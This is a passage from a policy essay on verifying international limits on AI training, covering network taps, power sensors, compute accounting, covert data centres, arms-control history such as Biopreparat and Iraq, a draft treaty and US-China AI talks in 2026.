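Even a perfect recording of the traffic between chips has to be interpreted. Baker and colleagues say the central unsolved problem is showing from this traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else. Engineers must also find or build suitable taps and set up small computing clusters that both sides can guard.

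### Power meters and other sensors

Sensors are the simplest of the three technical layers, and the least informative. A power meter on a server records how much electricity the server draws over time. This shows when and roughly how heavily the chips are being used, but it can't identify the model.

Baker and colleagues would therefore combine sensors with reruns, using reruns to check that the declared jobs are genuine and sensors to check whether those jobs account for all the computing. Like taps, sensors can be added to existing hardware, but they need tamper-proof server enclosures so that an owner can't feed them false readings. Researchers also need better ways to detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

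### Why the total has to add up

A developer could declare one honest training run, pass every check on it, and carry out a forbidden run on the remaining chips. The verifier therefore has to account for the whole site:

unexplained compute = total computed − declared training − declared inference − other declared work

The total amount of computation is hard to check because nobody measures it directly. A verifier can estimate it from the number of chips, their running time, and how efficiently they worked. But efficiency depends on the job, and a power meter can't show it, because a chip can draw a lot of power while working inefficiently.

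Suppose that an operator with 100,000 H100s says they were all busy with a declared run at 35% efficiency, but the same run could have reached 40%. At the higher efficiency, the run would have needed only seven-eighths of the chips' time. The other eighth is equivalent to 12,500 chips:

12,500 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

They could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. To rule this out, the verifier has to know how efficiently each declared job should run and what its power use should look like. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved research problems. They also warn that small uses of AI could go undetected within a sensor's margin of error, which is one reason they limit their scheme to large-scale computing.

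### Why a limit on pre-training is no longer enough

Early proposals could focus on pre-training because it used most of the computing that went into a model. Developers now also improve models greatly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, which is inference.

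Consider a model with 100 billion parameters and a limit of 10^25 FLOP on pre-training. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter for each token, the developer could pre-train it on 15 trillion tokens and stay within the limit:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. If the model then wrote 100 trillion tokens of attempts, the developer would use:

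2 × 10^11 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The token counts are invented, but they show how a developer could comply with the limit and then use twice as much computing to improve the model.

A limit on all training would in principle cover text that a model generates for use in training. To enforce it, the verifier would have to find out whether generated text went to customers or back into training, but the chips do much the same work in both cases. Models can also perform better on hard problems when they use more computing for each answer, so even the total computing used in training is not enough to establish how capable a system is in use.

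Several newer checks concentrate on inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that strict measures, such as erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, could make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around them.

Better verification can't fix a badly chosen rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier might prove that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations without showing that the model is safe. A group that monitors for human-level AI would also have to test the models, and the technical layers are useful mainly for proving that the tested model is the one in use.

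### What existed by late 2026

Interest in these methods grew quickly in 2026. In May, over 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which covered confidential computing, reruns, sensors and zero-knowledge proofs. But few people had built anything, and what they had built was small.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, describes two hardware projects. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing already has a testbed running on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the testbed, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. That arrangement deserves more confidence than a company's own demonstration, though Amodo Design's account gives no results from either project.

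| Project | What it involves | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* | Exact reruns of training on different chips | Demonstrated on small models in 2024 |
| Lucid Computing's testbed | Attacks on verification methods on H100 servers | Running |
| Amodo Design's pilot | Taps and reruns on one rack of H200s | Under construction |
| *Fides* | Open-source software for a tap that checks inference | Software testbed |
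| Cankaya and colleagues' fingerprinting device | Taps on all data entering and leaving a cluster | Design, with an estimated cost of a few months' work by a small team |
| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | A sealed chip with its own guarantee processor | Design |

A rack holds at most several dozen chips, so a successful pilot on one rack would still be far smaller in scale than a site with 100,000 chips. None of these projects shows that a verifier could catch a state determined to cheat.

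*Fides* also reports how Amodo Design graded the 17 pieces of engineering that its approach needs: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so there is a mistake somewhere, but either way most of the work was late or had not begun.

Amodo Design's approach features in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verifiable slowdown by the United States and China. Under the plan, data centres that train AI would have to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. As of late 2026, no data centre could prove this to a hostile government's satisfaction for a frontier training run.

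### Does monitoring have to wait?

Free Times reports, without naming a source, that the US government considers verification tools too immature to support an international treaty. According to the whole-lab inspection proposal in AI Frontiers, however, inspectors can start with existing records. Both views are correct, but for different kinds of agreement.

A complete shutdown takes the least technology to verify. A power meter is enough, because a site that normally draws 130 megawatts isn't training anything if it draws almost nothing. An agreement that allowed inference but banned training would need taps and reruns like those in the pilots, and one that allowed some training would need the methods furthest from completion. The LessWrong discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* includes a suggestion to begin with inference checks and to audit finished models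 until checks on training are ready.

David (in Somerville) (2026), who stresses that he isn't an expert, says in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. The technology therefore doesn't seem necessary for a treaty, but without it a treaty that rivals can trust would be far more expensive, and governments would be less likely to sign one.

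There is a strong case for paying for verification research before anyone needs it. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to speed up this work because their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible without preparation. Whistleblower programmes and outside audits can go ahead in the meantime because neither needs new hardware.

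Critics of Plan A called its rules for chips a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates controlled medicines in a similar way. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and few people call this Orwellian. The comparison is fair for paperwork at chip factories and very large data centres. It is less reassuring about the plan to eventually let either China or the United States halt the chips at any time, because no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. A system that only reports what chips have done would avoid this danger, but would leave enforcement to other means.

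Nuclear testing offers a precedent for signing a treaty first and verifying it later. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both said they would respect the limit, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo Design cites as a model for AI. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

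## Monitoring governments

Governments can hide an AI project in ways that companies can't. A government can classify the project, so that an engineer who describes it risks prison, whereas a company can do little more than dismiss or sue an informant. A government can also exempt the project from the reporting laws that apply to companies, refuse to let foreign inspectors in, and generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military reactor could power a site with 100,000 H100s without the public grid.

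### Which states could run a frontier project

Only the United States and China have enough chips and experts to attempt a secret project at the frontier. The United States has most of the world's AI chips and leading developers. China has far fewer chips, but a tenth of its known stock would fill a 100,000-chip data centre. Renting chips would be riskier for a secret project, because a foreign cloud company might notice the job or cut it off.

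Scher and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers who drafted a treaty against superintelligence, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. France, Britain and the Gulf states have some of the necessary money, researchers or data centres, but they depend heavily on American-designed chips.

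A government might not need a separate project, because it could order a leading company to work for it in secret, in a data centre that satellites mapped years ago. Monitors would then have no new building to find and would have to notice subtler changes, such as a company that stopped releasing models while its chips stayed busy.

### Watching without consent

States already watch one another without permission, using satellites, human sources and interception, which means listening to communications or breaking into computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using interception against AI developers, data centres and chip producers. An intercepted message about a delayed training run would be much better evidence of a site's purpose than a satellite photograph. However, a careful state would keep its AI project's computers off the internet, and recruiting a spy who can reach them may take years.

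The list of large sites to investigate is fairly short. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. The number has surely grown since, but an intelligence agency could still examine each one.

A state could also put its chips somewhere that satellites can't photograph. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Such a project is easiest to catch during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A navy with its own cable ships could avoid some of this monitoring by switching off their transmitters. Once the site was running, satellites could probably detect its heat only in very shallow or calm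 water. Underwater microphones and drones might still find it, especially if the countries involved agreed to host them.

### Biopreparat, the programme that intelligence missed

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Soon afterwards, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height, Biopreparat employed around 30,000 people at dozens of sites.

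Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, particularly after anthrax killed over 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax spreads naturally through livestock, so Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The West did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

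Biopreparat was hard to identify because its equipment had innocent uses. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, an example *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes from research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. AI chips pose the same problem, because a state could hide forbidden training behind a real commercial service, and most employees could honestly describe their work as civilian.

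Biopreparat also provides a test of the leak model discussed earlier. If it averaged 20,000 staff over its first 15 years, they spent 300,000 person-years keeping the secret before Pasechnik defected:

1 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 3.3 in a million per person per year

This is close to Grimes's lowest estimate of the leak rate, 4.09 in a million. The rate among people who understood the programme must have been higher, because many of the staff didn't know what their work was for. One case can't establish a rate, but at 3.3 in a million, an AI project with 2,000 people would have only a 2% chance of producing a defector in three years.

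### Iraq, the programme that wasn't there

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq hid much of its nuclear weapons programme from the United States, and it concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the hidden work came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was still pursuing banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2002 conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden things so well in the past that analysts didn't treat the lack of direct evidence as a reason for doubt.

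Iraq looked guilty because it obstructed inspectors at Saddam's palaces and at the offices of his Special Security Organisation. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He lived in the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the organisation that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime.

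An intelligence agency that always assumes the worst because of Biopreparat will repeat the mistake it made about Iraq. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) lists avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons of nuclear verification for AI. A refused inspection is some evidence of a secret AI project, but a government might also refuse because the building contains its code-breaking computers.

### Monitoring with consent

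Agreements give monitors access that spying can't. A state usually begins by declaring what it has, which for AI might mean its data centres, chips and large training runs. The state could lie, but the declaration makes hiding a large site riskier, because any large undeclared site is a violation whatever its chips are used for.

Monitors can then compare the declaration with other records. Baker and colleagues suggest asking data centre suppliers, since data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips. Inspectors could also check buildings for hidden rooms and question unlikely explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

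Resident inspectors live near a site and watch it continuously. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors spent years outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched one in Utah. Resident inspectors work well at known sites, but they can't search for undeclared ones.

Challenge inspections are meant to fill that gap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the country, and can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site. The state can also cover sensitive equipment and restrict which rooms the inspectors enter.

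No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even though the United States has publicly accused other members of violations. A state that asks for an inspection may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused looks innocent, even if it moved the evidence in time. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but states have less reason to fear it after almost thirty years in which nobody has used it.

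A delay of 108 hours would give a government ample time to delete an AI model and its training records, which takes minutes. Removing 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment in that time would be difficult, especially with inspectors watching the exits. A challenge inspection could therefore establish that a hidden data centre exists, but might never show what it had trained.

International nuclear inspectors have a similar power, called a special inspection. In 1993, they used it to follow up on the North Korean plutonium samples described earlier, asking to visit two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although the inspectors didn't get into the buildings, other governments learned from the request that something was wrong.

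Most arms control agreements have much weaker monitoring than this. AMC Insights reports that nearly 40% have no oversight. Some of the rest rely on states' reports about themselves, which nobody checks.

### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason why arms control is rare. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to make sure it doesn't. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states won't reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one to an arms race.

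Leaving out the discount on future gains, their condition for deterring cheating is:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm in secret succeeds, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, S is the benefit from the deal that the cheater would lose, G is the gain from successful cheating, and k is its cost. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation. The expected punishment depends partly on λ because, in the model, success becomes public at once.

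Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The temptation is then 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7, so the monitor must catch at least 62.5% of attempts. If G rises to 50, it must catch 87.5%. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch more than 75% would reveal how to disable the inspected state's air defences. An agreement is then possible when G is 40 but not when G is 50.

Human-level AI could make the condition very hard to meet. G would be enormous if the first state to build such AI gained a lasting advantage. A state might also keep its success secret and so escape the model's automatic punishment. And the chips that inspectors want to examine may be in the same building as intelligence or military work.

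Some military technologies are easier to monitor than others, as attempts to limit warships and aircraft between the world wars show. The great powers limited the number and size of their large warships in the 1920s without needing inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. They reached no such limits on aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so verification would have meant inspecting industry closely, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. A gigawatt data centre, like a battleship, takes years to build in plain view. Its use is harder to verify because, like an aircraft factory, it can serve both civilian and military purposes.

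### Daley's three warnings

Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, applies this argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop. He warns that solving one problem with such an agreement can make another worse.

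His first warning is that evidence of compliance also exposes secrets. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and which sites support its military.

He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. An AI system could combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data to work out a laboratory's schedule. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state also has to worry about future AI systems, since its rival could store the data and analyse it again in ten years.

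Daley also warns that politicians decide how much verification is enough, as they did with the inspection numbers in 1963. He gives the example of a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity, which produces weaker seismic waves than one in solid rock. Hiding a test this way was possible, but it would have been difficult and might have left other evidence. Opponents of a test ban emphasised that somebody could get away with it, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be.

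These problems can make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

The opponents Daley describes already exist. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research organisation, claims that China wants arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. If so, the United States has a good reason to insist on strong verification. But inspections cannot disprove a claim about China's intentions, so some opponents would remain unconvinced however good the technology became.

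### How to make inspections acceptable

Checks that reveal only whether a state is complying can reduce the conflict between proof and secrecy. Daley calls this "filterability". The inspected state should be able to confirm what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, rather than trust it to ignore everything else. The hashes and network taps described earlier are attempts to do this. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

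A trusted third party could instead inspect everything and report only violations, keeping the rest secret. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to believe the third party was impartial and safe from foreign spies. Many governments wouldn't believe this, because US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government.

States could also agree on a narrower rule. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting INF inspectors visit missile facilities at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In later talks, it proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations from this system, but both sides thought it was good enough. A comparable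 AI rule might cover only runs above 10^27 FLOP at a short list of sites. It would expose fewer secrets, but states could do more without breaking it.

Daley's own example relies on a shared interest in early warning. If two rivals can't agree to slow down, each might still want to know when the other starts an unusually large training run, so that neither panics over a rumour. This would work best if neither expected a small lead to last, because a country that thought its lead might become permanent would lose by giving its rival warning.

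How the leading country sees its own position is therefore crucial. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the lead is closer to the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, he may be giving up useful warning to protect a short-lived advantage.

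Monitoring also has to detect forbidden training runs early. Daley notes that discovering one after someone has copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning. He wants checks during training, a quick way to demand inspections, and penalties agreed in advance. He also recommends that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. A group of scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, which would be far too slow for AI. Panda similarly proposes an exchange between verification experts and recommends preparing the technical work even while an agreement looks unlikely.

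### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a much stricter agreement. It would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries that didn't join, and limit how much training its members could do. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) distinguish treaties that deny states access to a technology, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from those that limit quantities, such as New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear forces. The draft would do both.

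The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so its rules rely on compute:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 FLOP and the relevant ban | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
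| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in monitored facilities |

A cluster of 16 H100s falls just within the unmonitored size. At the 40% efficiency used throughout, it performs 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so reaching the main limit would take almost five years:

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

But it could reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about six months, so the 16-chip rule does much more to prevent new models than to stop people from improving models they already have.

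Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an executive council, with a technical organisation to track chips and inspect data centres. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. The organisation's head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues assume that neither country would rely entirely on the inspectors, so each would also keep using its own satellites and spies.

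The draft treaty has a serious weakness if the United States or China, its two leading members, cheats. The executive council approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions need the agreement of every member, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection proceeds unless a large majority objects. If either country can veto inspections, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and then decide whether to impose sanctions, leave the treaty or attack.

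Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government has the political will to adopt the full treaty, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures. They think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but may appear as governments recognise how much is at stake.

### Would anyone find a large covert project?

The AI Futures Project, which proposed the slowdown called Plan A, describes a scenario in which a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The group thinks a project of that size would very likely be discovered, though it is more confident about what better lie detectors and chip checks could achieve by 2040. It also expects the covert project to progress slowly, because the project would have only about 0.5% as much compute as AI research done openly.

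This is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A project with 500,000 would need at least five sites of the largest size, or fifty of the smallest.

Splitting the project makes each site harder to find, but gives the monitor more chances. Suppose that each of fifty small sites had a 5% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a monitor found at least one would be:

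1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The 5% figure is invented, and the chances of finding each site wouldn't be fully independent, since a state that hid one site well would probably hide the others well too. Still, finding one site could expose the whole project, because investigators could trace that site's suppliers and staff to the others.

A single site of 100,000 chips is more worrying. It would give the monitor only one target to find, and within a year it could exceed every training limit in the treaty proposals discussed earlier. The AI Futures Project's argument that a covert project would be slow is also less reassuring under a strict treaty. If everyone else has stopped at 10^24 FLOP, a covert project could take the lead even if it were small by today's standards.

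Both analyses suggest that an agreement is riskiest at the beginning. A state that wants to hide chips has to divert them before a register records them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if every new chip were tracked from then on, monitors would need to search for hidden capacity only once.

### Threats of sabotage need the same evidence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage scheme introduced at the start, needs no treaty or inspectors. But a state can't attack a site it hasn't found, and the threat of attack won't deter a rival that expects to stay hidden.

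Even a state that has found the site may misjudge how advanced the project is. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is dangerously close in a given year, and that intelligence sounds the alarm in 90% of cases where it is and 5% of cases where it isn't. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

With these invented numbers, nearly three in four attacks would hit a country that wasn't close to building human-level AI. Governments sometimes act on false alarms, as in the invasion of Iraq.

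An attack may also lead a government to continue the work in secret. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme that used other methods, and foreign intelligence failed to discover most of it before the Gulf War. With AI, bombing a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

Threats of sabotage could also make inspections harder to negotiate, because a declaration of where a country keeps its AI chips would show attackers what to target. A government that expected attacks would want to hide its best chips even if it had no plan to break an agreement.

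### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China began a formal AI dialogue in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House hadn't specified which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would share, or when it would open.

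The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aim as greater transparency between the two leading AI powers. But War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement. It classes them not as arms control but as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings.

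Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspections, declarations of chips or notice of training runs, so the dialogue still involved no monitoring. A promise to keep humans involved would be especially hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

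The meeting was friendly, but the two governments were still in dispute over AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The rules could make it harder for Chinese developers to rent computing power abroad, but they are American controls, not a joint monitoring agreement. Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

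The incident channel could still become useful for monitoring. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. The American and Chinese governments could use their channel to give similar notice of very large training runs. A government could leave out any run it wanted to hide, but each notice would give the other side something specific to check with satellites and spies.
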